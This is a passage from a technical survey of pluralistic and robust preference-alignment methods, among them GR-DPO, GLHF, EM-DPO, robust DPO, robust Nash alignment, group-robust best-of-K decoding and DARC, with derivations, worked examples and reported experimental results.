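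The method does not account for disagreement among users, as the two groups in the earlier example show. When 90% of users score the first response 1 and the second −1, and the rest do the reverse, the average rewards are 0.8 and −0.8. With an error budget of 1, the method always sends the first response, because no error of that size could reverse the ranking. Its regret for the average user is zero for any error within the budget, but every member of the minority gets the response they like less. The method's lead in the gold-reward experiments is therefore evidence that it limits damage from reward-model errors, but not evidence of how well it serves users who disagree.

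A developer can face both problems at once, especially when a small group's reward model is trained on few comparisons. The developer could give each group its own error budget, with larger budgets for groups that supplied less data, and minimize the largest regret over groups and errors together. However, large budgets push a policy towards equal probabilities, so the learned preferences of the groups that most need protection would count for least.

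## Training on preference data divided by group

A developer can protect groups without building a reward model for each of them. In DPO, the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's implies a reward, so the policy itself can be used to score responses. If the comparisons are labeled by group, the developer can measure how well one policy fits each group's choices and give more weight in training to the groups it fits worst, as GR-DPO does.

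For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, let

$$h_\pi(x,y^+,y^-)=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

be the policy's margin, which is positive when training has made the preferred response relatively more likely. The loss for group $g$ is the average DPO loss over that group's comparisons $D_g$:

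$$L_g(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D_g}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big].$$

Ordinary DPO averages over the whole dataset, which favours the groups that supplied the most comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues minimize the largest group loss instead:

$$\min_\pi\max_g L_g(\pi)=\min_\pi\max_{\alpha}\sum_g\alpha_g L_g(\pi),\qquad \alpha_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\alpha_g=1.$$

The two forms are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The second form describes a game in which one player chooses the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses the group weights $\alpha$ to raise it. The uncertainty set therefore contains every mixture of the groups' datasets.

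### How the group weights change

Each training step draws one comparison, picking groups in proportion to their size. If the comparison comes from group $g$ and has loss $\ell$, the algorithm updates that group's weight:

$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\alpha_g\exp\!\Big(\eta_\alpha\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),$$

where $N$ is the total number of comparisons, $N_g$ is the number from group $g$, and $\eta_\alpha$ sets the speed. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step on the policy, with a step size proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$. A group with 10% of the data comes up in a tenth of the steps, but each of its steps counts ten times as much, so size alone gives no group an advantage. (The published description of the algorithm omits the minus sign from the DPO loss. Taken literally, it would reduce the weight of badly fitted groups.)

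Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.5 and 0.9, and $\eta_\alpha$ is 0.01. After 100 steps the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60, and after 500 steps about 0.12 and 0.88. The weights depend on accumulated loss, so the second group keeps its extra weight even after its loss falls to the first group's level. Its weight shrinks only if the first group's loss becomes larger.

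Ramesh and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the largest group loss is expected to exceed its best achievable value by an amount of order $T^{-1/2}$, so halving this excess takes about four times as many steps. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, convex in the parameters and does not change too sharply, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex set. These conditions hold if training adjusts only the model's last layer, because the margin is then linear in the parameters, but not if it adjusts every layer, as it did in the language-model experiment. The result also applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, whereas the published algorithm returns the final parameters.

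Minimizing the largest loss can make the average worse, so Ramesh and colleagues also give a blended objective:

$$L_\chi(\pi)=(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g L_g(\pi)+\chi\max_g L_g(\pi).$$

The $\mu_g$ are fixed weights, which may be equal, and $\chi$ runs from 0 for the average to 1 for the worst case. For two groups with losses of 0.5 and 0.9, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi=0.5$, the objective is 0.80. With $G$ groups and equal $\mu_g$, each group's weight is at least $(1-\chi)/G$. A minimum on each preference weight produced the same blend for the tablet responses. The researchers leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

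### The prompt contains the group label

GR-DPO adds the user's group to the prompt both during and after training. The policy can therefore learn one answer for "nurse: how do I divide these tablets?" and another for "patient: how do I divide these tablets?"

Giving the policy group labels changes what the worst-case objective does. Suppose two groups always disagree about which of two responses is better. Without labels, any margin that fits one group misfits the other, so the policy minimises the larger of the two groups' losses by favouring neither response, which leaves both losses at $\log 2\approx 0.69$. With labels, the policy can favour a different response for each group and bring both losses close to zero.

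Ramesh and colleagues prove a related result for the KL-regularized reward objective. When the prompt contains the group label, the policy that maximizes the ordinary objective also maximizes the worst group's value, because it can serve each group separately without a tradeoff. Any difference between GR-DPO and ordinary DPO must then come from limited data, limited model capacity or unfinished training. GR-DPO addresses unequal learning across known groups, but it doesn't protect users whose group is unknown when the model answers. The user with the old tablets is therefore protected only if the system knows which label to attach.

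Ramesh and colleagues ran small simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, averaging the results over 20 random seeds. When the groups differed only in size, giving more weight to the smaller group's comparisons worked nearly as well as GR-DPO. When one group's preferences were also harder to learn, GR-DPO had a clearly lower worst-group loss. The researchers expect GR-DPO to have no significant advantage over standard methods when the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

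### A test on opinions from five countries

The language-model experiment used Gemma-2B and questions from international opinion surveys. The groups were Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country, asked how its people would answer a question and listed the options. The preferred response was the letter of the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. Ramesh and colleagues used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

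They trained with GR-IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). A dataset often records each pair only once, so the preferred response seems to win every time. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by widening the margin, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. IPO avoids this by aiming for a fixed margin:

$$L_g^{\text{IPO}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{D_g}\Big[\Big(h_\pi-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

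This experiment used a $\beta$ of 0.01, so the target margin is 50 and a policy identical to the reference model has a loss of 2,500. The step size for the group weights was $5\times10^{-7}$, so at the start of training one comparison from Egypt raised that country's weight by only about 0.6% before rescaling.

Averaged over five random seeds, GR-IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy than IPO for the worst group, and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups. Ramesh and colleagues report these results only in plots, which show the worst group's accuracy between 65% and 80% and its loss above 1,400 for both methods, so both policies remained well short of the target margin. No country's weight reached 0.5 during GR-IPO training.

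The second and fifth groups had the worst results both before and after training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. In that case, a lack of data would not explain Japan's poor result, because Japan supplied the most data. This would fit the researchers' view that some countries' answers were harder for the base model to predict.

The test is small, however. A tenth of Egypt's data is 57 questions, so an accuracy of about 72% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't remove this error if the test questions stay the same. The setup also hides disagreement within a country, since a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same preferred response.

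### The largest loss may be unavoidable

A group can have a high loss because the policy serves it badly, or because its members disagree so much that no policy could predict their choices. GR-DPO treats these cases alike. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, object that GR-DPO controls the largest training loss but not how far each group's loss exceeds the lowest that group could have. A group whose loss is below the maximum may therefore still be far from its own optimum.

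Suppose the members of one group split 60 to 40 on every comparison, while another group splits 95 to 5.

| Group | Current loss | Best achievable loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits 60 to 40 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Splits 95 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

GR-DPO shifts weight towards the first group, although that group's loss can hardly be reduced. Because the prompt contains the group label, the policy could cut the second group's loss to 0.20 without affecting the first group, but the largest loss would still be the first group's 0.68. The result about coinciding optima doesn't remove the problem, because the ordinary optimum is only one of many policies with the best worst-group value, and others can serve the better-off groups poorly.

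One fix is to subtract each group's best achievable loss before taking the maximum, which turns the worst-case rule into minimax regret. The developer would have to estimate those best losses, for instance by training a separate model for each group.

Brodkey and colleagues propose a different method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which compares policies by the welfare of the people who receive the responses. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response to a fixed prompt. A group's distortion is the average utility it would get from the best single distribution over responses, divided by the average utility it gets from the learned policy. A distortion of 1 means the two averages are equal, and a distortion of 2 means the learned policy gives the group half as much utility. The groups may overlap, but the developer must list them in advance and know which groups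 each user belongs to, both in training and after deployment.

GLHF keeps a distribution over responses, called a specialist, for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' specialists. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the specialist and weight of every group the user belongs to. The final policy is the average of the policies from every round. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

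The welfare guarantee assumes that a user prefers response $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(U(a)-U(b)))$, where $U$ is the user's utility and $\kappa$ measures how reliably choices follow it. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\kappa+1}{e^\kappa-1}.$$

The bound is about 1.08 when $\kappa=1$ and 2.07 when $\kappa=4$. More reliable choices give a weaker bound because they carry less information about how much users care. Someone who always picks the better response makes the same choice whether its advantage is tiny or huge. No method can guarantee a better factor in every case. But if almost all members of a group share a favourite response, and the policy is allowed to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

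The experiments compared GLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in pairwise comparisons. The first experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups such as parents and people who work from home. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas, each rating six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group.

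| Method | Coffee | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with group memberships | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group memberships | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Knowing the groups clearly helped, but on the coffee data, serving a coffee at random came close to GLHF and beat both methods that ignored the groups. For the results in the table, the training choices followed the ratings except for ties, which makes $\kappa$ infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. With noisier choices ($\kappa=4$), GLHF with group memberships reached 1.09 on coffee and 1.06 on the science answers, versus 1.23 and 1.32 for the better of the two methods that ignored the groups. Neither experiment trained a language model or included GR-DPO, so they support the case for group-specific benchmarks but don't show how much GR-DPO loses by lacking them.

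### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Many datasets record who made each choice but not what kind of user that person is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) addresses this with EM-DPO, which assumes that every user belongs to one of $K$ hidden types and trains a policy for each type. It uses expectation-maximization (EM), which MaxMin-RLHF also adapts to cluster users.

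Training alternates between two steps. Let $s_k$ be the estimated share of users with type $k$, and let $P_k$ be the probability that the policy for type $k$ gives to a recorded choice, based on its implied rewards. For each user $i$, the first step estimates the probability of each type:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{s_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of user } i)}{\sum_{k'}s_{k'}\prod_j P_{k'}(\text{choice } j \text{ of user } i)}.$$

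The second step sets $s_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over users and retrains each policy with DPO, weighting user $i$'s comparisons by $\gamma_{ik}$. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF's hard assignment, this lets a user whose type is uncertain contribute to several policies, in proportion to the probabilities $\gamma_{ik}$.

The developer has to choose $K$, and the result can depend on the starting point. Chidambaram and colleagues start from an ordinary clustering of the users but warn that the procedure may still converge to a poor solution. They also acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously.

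### Why a choice between two responses may not be enough

Even unlimited data may not reveal the hidden types if each user makes only one choice between two responses. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which half the users have the opposite preferences to the other half. If a user of the first type prefers $y_1$ with probability $q$, a user of the second type prefers it with probability $1-q$. Across the population, each response wins half the time whatever the value of $q$, so the data look the same as if everyone were indifferent.

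Asking users to choose the best of three responses can separate these cases. For example, the rewards for short, medium and long responses might be −2, 0 and 2 for users who like detail, and 2, 0 and −2 for users who like brevity. Under the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a user chooses a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
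|---|---|---|---|
| Half like detail, half like brevity | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Any two of the answers would still split the divided population evenly. The unpopular middle option gives the division away.

The general result comes from econometrics and covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with weights that vary from user to user. Given infinitely many users, one choice from each user among at least three responses determines the whole distribution of weights if the responses vary enough along every feature, the responses a user sees do not depend on that user's preferences, and extreme weights are not too common.

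The alternative is to ask each user for more comparisons. A developer can work out a single user's weights from enough varied comparisons, but the number required grows with the number of features. Some special cases need far fewer. In the example above, two comparisons per user would show that people who pick the longer answer once tend to pick it again. The negative result therefore doesn't rule out methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which cluster users who have each made many choices.

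Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on 990 phrases describing personality traits. They simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each user. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked pairs of phrases correctly.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
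| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate policies trained on true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Training on choices among three responses improved results for both opposed personalities, though they remained far below the results with true labels. Some of the gain may be because a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two. On the third personality, ordinary DPO did best of the methods that didn't use labels.

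### One policy for users of unknown type

EM-DPO produces several policies, which is little help if the system doesn't know which one a new user needs. A second algorithm, MinMax Regret Aggregation, combines them into one policy that requires no label. For type $k$ it defines the regret of a policy as

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k],\qquad r_k(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

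where $\pi_k^*$ is the policy that EM-DPO trained for that type. The aim is to minimize the largest regret, counting negative values as zero, plus a KL penalty. As with regret in general, the types' scores don't need a common zero point.

Solving this problem directly would require generating text from the combined policy throughout training while keeping all $K$ policies in memory. Chidambaram and colleagues use a less demanding approximation. They give each type a weight $w_k$, train briefly with DPO, measure the regrets, and multiply each weight by an exponential of that type's regret before training again. User $i$'s comparisons have weight $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{ik}$. If the type weights are 0.3 and 0.7, a user with type probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets a weight of $0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.4=0.46$.

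They tested the combination on the personality data and on opinion surveys from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, for which they simulated 1,500 training users who each answered 32 questions. The table gives the largest regret.

| Method | Opinion surveys | Personality phrases |
|---|---|---|
| MinMax Regret Aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Random choice among the EM-DPO policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

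Compared with ordinary DPO, the method nearly halved the largest regret on the surveys and reduced it by 17% on the personality data. These regrets are calculated from the types and rewards that EM-DPO inferred, so they leave out any user whose preferences the clustering missed.

### Robustness without groups

Distributionally robust DPO dispenses with types and lets the whole dataset differ from the comparisons that the model will meet after deployment. If $P$ is the distribution of the training comparisons and $\ell_\pi(z)$ is the loss on comparison $z$, the objective is

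$$\min_\pi\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_\pi(z)\big].$$

The uncertainty set is a ball of distributions $Q$ with radius $\rho$ around the data. Two versions appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and they protect against different changes in the data because one measures the distance $D$ by KL divergence and the other by Wasserstein distance.

A KL ball can change how often each comparison occurs, but it cannot add comparisons that the data lack. The worst distribution in the ball has the form

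$$Q(z)\;\propto\;P(z)\,\exp\!\big(\ell_\pi(z)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the radius grows. For example, take four equally common comparisons with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.6. With a radius of about 0.19, $\lambda$ is 1 and the worst case gives them weights of 13%, 15%, 18% and 54%. The expected loss rises from 0.65 to 1.02. GR-DPO uses a similar exponential rule to weight groups, whereas this one weights individual comparisons.

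The KL version can cover a hidden minority, but only with a large radius. If a group supplied a share $s$ of the comparisons, the distribution that contains only that group lies at a KL divergence of $-\log s$ from the data. This is 2.3 for a 10% group and 4.6 for a 1% group. A ball that contains the 10% group also contains any other subset of the same size, including the one with the most labelling mistakes. Comparisons with wrong labels tend to have high losses, so training may put the most weight on fitting them.

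A Wasserstein ball lets the comparisons themselves change. It can include reversed preferences, as well as prompts and responses that resemble the training data without appearing in it. Suppose the only permitted change is to reverse a comparison, and each reversal counts as a distance of 1. A radius of 0.05 then allows 5% of the data to be reversed. Reversing a comparison with $\beta h_\pi=u$ raises its loss from $-\log\sigma(u)$ to $-\log\sigma(-u)$, an increase of exactly $u$, so the worst case reverses the comparisons with the largest margins $u$. At $u=4$, the loss rises from 0.02 to 4.02, so training against the worst case discourages extreme margins.

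When the data can change continuously and the radius $\rho$ is small, the robust loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus $\rho$ times a measure of how steeply the loss changes with the data. Text has no natural distance, so the developer must choose one, perhaps between numerical representations of the responses. That choice determines which users count as similar to those in the dataset.

### Hedging without a scalar reward

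DPO and its robust versions assume that each user, or each group, ranks responses by a hidden reward. Preferences pooled from several people may not fit any such ranking. Different majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, work directly with the table of pairwise preference probabilities. They start from NLHF, in which a policy competes with the strongest possible opponent. Their method also allows the probabilities to change. If $p^\star_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that response $i$ beats response $j$, the uncertainty set for a prompt contains every table $p$ with

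$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p^\star_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-p^\star_{ij}}\Big]\le\rho.$$

All the pairs share the budget $\rho$, so a large change to one leaves less for the others. Turning a 52% preference into a 48% preference takes only 0.003, while reducing an 80% preference to an even split takes 0.22. Narrow majorities are therefore the easiest to overturn, and a policy that relies on one is fragile.

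The method looks for the policy that maximizes its lowest win rate across all combinations of opponent and table, with KL penalties that keep both the policy and its opponent near the reference model. That lowest win rate is guaranteed for every table in the set, but it cannot exceed 50%, because an opponent can always copy the policy.

Finding the worst opponent and the worst table together is hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed limit on changes to the table with a penalty $\gamma$, which creates an easier game with four players: the policy, the opponent, the table and the penalty. The solution to this game never overstates the guaranteed value. After $T$ steps, the policy falls short of the best one by at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ plus a term of order $T^{-1/2}$, where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest penalty allowed.

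The second term can be large. The proof requires $\gamma_{\min}$ to be at least $1/(4\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\tau=0.05$ and $\rho=0.2$, as in one of the experiments, the term is at least 1, and win rates can only range from 0 to 1. The term disappears only under a stronger assumption about the price. None of the three experiments verifies the guarantee.

The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. Majority preferences among the responses formed a cycle, and one of the majorities was very narrow. When training and testing used the same uncertainty budget, the robust policy improved the worst-case value on every prompt, by an average of 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 for budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. But the policy trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary policy when the test budget was only 0.05 or 0.1.

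The second experiment is closer to the problem of unknown users. Three simulated groups preferred detailed, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews, and training used an equal mixture of their preferences. The researchers then varied the mixture and counted how often the robust policy beat the ordinary NLHF policy. The robust policy won under at least 76.6% of the sampled mixtures for every pair of training and test budgets, and a small training budget worked better than a large one. But even the widest test set excluded mixtures in which one group made up more than about 82% of the population, so the experiment didn't test users who belonged entirely to one group. The count also doesn't measure how large each win was.

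In the third experiment, Ahmed and colleagues adapted the method to generate summaries with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three language models not used in training judged summaries for 1,000 prompts at each of two training budgets. They preferred the robust policy's summaries between 57.7% and 73.2% of the time in five of the six comparisons, and 49.2% of the time in the sixth. Because the judges' preferences differed from those used in training, this is some evidence that the policy works for preferences it wasn't trained on, although no people took part.

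## Choosing among complete responses

A developer can also apply the worst-case rule without any training, by using it to pick among finished answers. Yoon, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, do this with best-of-K. The system samples $K$ complete responses from the reference model, scores each one on every criterion, and returns the response with the highest minimum:

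$$\hat y=\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\;\min_{g}\;r_g(x,y_k).$$

The "group" in the title refers to the reward models, one for each criterion, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or conciseness. The method needs no information about the user's weights, and it returns the one of the $K$ candidates with the highest worst-case score over all weightings. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it needs reward models with a common zero point, but it applies the worst-case rule to each prompt separately instead of to averages over many prompts.

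Yoon and colleagues use best-of-K to demonstrate the worst-case objective and suggest that later work could find more practical algorithms. Son and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later applied the rule to successive blocks of a response.

### What the sample contains

Suppose the reference model answers the question about the tablets with A 60% of the time, B 5%, C 25% and D 10%. Ranked by their lowest scores, the answers from best to worst are B, C, A, D. The system therefore returns B if the sample contains it, otherwise C, otherwise A, and D only if the sample contains nothing else.

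| $K$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 24% | 19% | 57% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 56% | 44% | under 0.1% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |

With four samples, the user will most likely get C, which gives most of the instructions. With 64, the user will almost certainly get B, the general explanation. A developer who picks $K$ to fit a computing budget therefore also decides how cautious the answers will be.

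The system can return only responses it has sampled. The chance that a response appears in the sample is at most $K$ times its probability under the reference model, so selection can't multiply any response's probability by more than $K$. With $K=16$, an answer that has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the reference model has at most a 16 in 10,000 chance of reaching the user, however well it scores. Fine-tuning can raise the probability of a high-scoring answer beyond this limit if the KL penalty is weak enough.

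The same limit keeps the system's output close to the reference model. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues show that the KL divergence between best-of-K and the reference model is at most $\log K-(K-1)/K$, which many papers had given as the exact value. The bound holds for any way of ranking the responses, including by their lowest score. At $K=16$ the bound is 1.84, while the actual divergence in the tablet example is about 1.58. At $K=1{,}000$ the bound is still only about 5.9.

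### When more samples make the answer worse

A larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that a reward model badly overrates. For example, suppose a reward model scores 99% of responses correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% have quality 0, but the model scores them above 1. Best-of-K returns one of these overrated responses whenever the sample contains one. Otherwise it returns the best of $K$ correctly scored responses, which has an average quality of $K/(K+1)$. Overall, the returned response has an average quality of $0.99^K\cdot K/(K+1)$.

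| $K$ | Average quality of the returned response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

The decline comes from rare but large errors. If quality and error were independent and both normally distributed, a higher score would always indicate a better response on average, and extra samples would keep helping, though by less each time.

Real reward models can produce such a decline. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-K got worse beyond 16 samples when 25% of the preference labels were noisy. Real annotators disagree at about that rate, presumably in part because their preferences differ. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues also find that adding samples can reduce quality. They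 propose an algorithm that penalizes high-scoring responses whose scores are uncertain. It sets the size of the penalty separately from the number of samples, and they prove that extra computation then never makes the answers worse.

Using the minimum over criteria gives only partial protection. Suppose the sample includes a response with full instructions followed by several stock disclaimers. Its helpfulness is 0.90 and its true harmlessness is 0.10, but the disclaimers lead the harmlessness model to score it 0.50. Its lowest score is therefore 0.50, higher than B's 0.45. The helpfulness model can't correct this error because it measures a different criterion, though a second harmlessness model in an ensemble might.

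### Penalizing disagreement

The minimum also ignores how many people dislike a response. If one rater in twenty scores a response 0.2 and the rest score it 0.9, it ranks no higher than a response that everyone scores 0.2. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use a softer penalty. DARC stands for Disagreement-Aware Alignment via Risk-Constrained Decoding, and the paper appeared at ICML 2026. It treats satisfaction with a response as a quantity $r$ that varies from rater to rater with distribution $P$, and gives the response the entropic score

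$$V_b=-\frac1b\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-br}\big].$$

Low ratings produce the largest exponentials, so they count for more than high ones. The parameter $b$, which is positive, controls how much more.

The entropic score is also a worst case over populations of raters. Suppose an adversary can replace $P$ with another population $Q$, but has to pay a price of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)/b$. The adversary wants to make the average rating plus this price as low as possible. Let $M=\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-br}]$ and define a population $Q^*$ by $Q^*(r)=P(r)\,e^{-br}/M$. Then

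$$\log\frac{Q(r)}{P(r)}=\log\frac{Q(r)}{Q^*(r)}-br-\log M.$$

Averaging both sides over $Q$, dividing by $b$ and moving the average rating to the left gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\frac1b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac1b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\frac1b\log M.$$

The last term is $V_b$ and doesn't depend on $Q$. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. Therefore

$$\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\frac1b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}=V_b.$$

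When $b$ is small, changing the population is heavily penalized, so the adversary changes it very little. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives $V_b\approx\mu-b\sigma^2/2$, where $\mu$ is the mean rating and $\sigma^2$ its variance. As $b$ approaches zero, the variance term disappears, leaving the average rule.

When $b$ is large, the lowest rating dominates. If there are $n$ ratings and the lowest is $m$, the average of the $n$ exponentials lies between $e^{-bm}/n$ and $e^{-bm}$, so

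$$m\;\le\;V_b\;\le\;m+\frac{\log n}{b}.$$

The gap closes as $b$ grows, until only the worst-case rule remains. The table shows this change for the tablet responses when half the raters care only about helpfulness and the other half only about harmlessness.

| $b$ | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (average) | 0.600 | 0.475 | 0.550 | 0.400 | A |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.475 | 0.539 | 0.380 | A |
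| 5 | 0.429 | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.313 | C |
| 10 | 0.369 | 0.472 | 0.464 | 0.267 | B |
| Very large (minimum) | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.200 | B |

At $b=5$, the worst population for A is 95% harmlessness raters and 5% helpfulness raters. For C, whose two scores are closer together, it is 82% and 18%.

DARC therefore assumes that future users resemble the raters but may come in different proportions. It doesn't need group labels, but a type of user missing from the ratings has no influence, no matter how large $b$ is.

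Unlike the minimum, the entropic score $V_b$ depends on the size of each group of raters. If a share $s$ of raters all give a response the score $m$, then $V_b$ is at most $m+\log(1/s)/b$. For a group with 10% of the raters, $V_b$ is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 above the group's score once $b$ reaches about 23. For a group with 1%, $b$ has to reach about 46. A few pranksters therefore have less influence than they would under the minimum, but a small minority with a serious objection is also less protected.

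Zou and colleagues test two variants alongside the basic rule. DARC-$\tau$ excludes responses whose average rating exceeds their entropic score by more than a limit $\tau$, unless that would exclude all of them. DARC-$\epsilon$ takes every response whose entropic score is within $\epsilon$ of the best, then picks the one raters disagree about least. With $b=5$ and $\epsilon=0.03$, DARC-$\epsilon$ would shortlist C and B and return B, because B's two scores differ by only 0.05.

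### How DARC estimates disagreement

If several people have rated each candidate, DARC can calculate the score directly from their ratings. That is rarely possible while a user waits for an answer, so Zou and colleagues also make several versions of a response with small changes in style, score each version with a reward model and use the standard deviation of the scores as a substitute. Using 4 to 16 altered versions adds only 1.5% to 3.2% to the response time, because generating the candidates takes most of the time.

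The standard deviation measures how much the wording affects the reward model's score, so it is only a substitute measure of disagreement between people. Zou and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.65 between the two, which falls to 0.41 after they control for average reward and length. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 with the highest substitute measure, compared with the 20 expected by chance. The researchers recommend the measure for finding prompts that people should check, and do not treat it as a calibrated estimate of disagreement. It can also miss problems that don't depend on style. For example, an answer with a dangerous dose might score the same in every rewording even if nurses and patients disagree about it.

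### What DARC gains and what it costs

The automatic tests used two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two sets of prompts, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. The table compares DARC-$\epsilon$ with ordinary best-of-K, which picks the response with the highest average reward.

| Model and prompts | Average reward: best-of-K | Average reward: DARC-$\epsilon$ | Sensitivity to style: best-of-K | Sensitivity to style: DARC-$\epsilon$ |
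|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MT-Bench | 4.53 | 4.46 | 6.50 | 5.29 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 4.52 | 4.38 | 7.46 | 5.60 |
| Qwen, MT-Bench | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.54 | 2.96 |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 3.29 | 3.18 | 3.11 | 2.36 |

Compared with best-of-K, DARC-$\epsilon$ lowered the average reward by 0.07 to 0.14 and the sensitivity to style by 16% to 25%. On the 20% of prompts where best-of-K was most sensitive, the loss in reward was larger, at 0.09 to 0.30. Some loss is inevitable because best-of-K already picks the candidate with the highest average. The lower sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks because DARC-$\epsilon$ chooses responses using that same measure.

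Human ratings provide a better test. Zou and colleagues collected several ratings for each response to the MT-Bench prompts. They used some raters' ratings to select responses and the others' to evaluate the selections.

| Prompts and measure | Best-of-K | DARC | DARC-$\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts: average rating | 7.56 | 7.84 | 8.08 |
| All prompts: standard deviation between raters | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
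| All prompts: average rating on the worst 10% of prompts | 6.73 | 7.36 | 7.62 |
| Most disputed 20%: average rating | 7.62 | 8.18 | 8.34 |
| Most disputed 20%: standard deviation between raters | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

By this measure, average quality did not fall, and DARC-$\epsilon$ gained half a point. This is surprising because the method gives up some estimated quality to reduce disagreement. One possible explanation is that the penalty also prevents mistakes in selection. If a response has only a few, widely varying ratings, its high average may be luck, and best-of-K is especially likely to pick the luckiest of many candidates.

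Zou and colleagues' statistical analysis fits this explanation. With $n$ ratings per response, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's true average is at least

$$\hat\mu-c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

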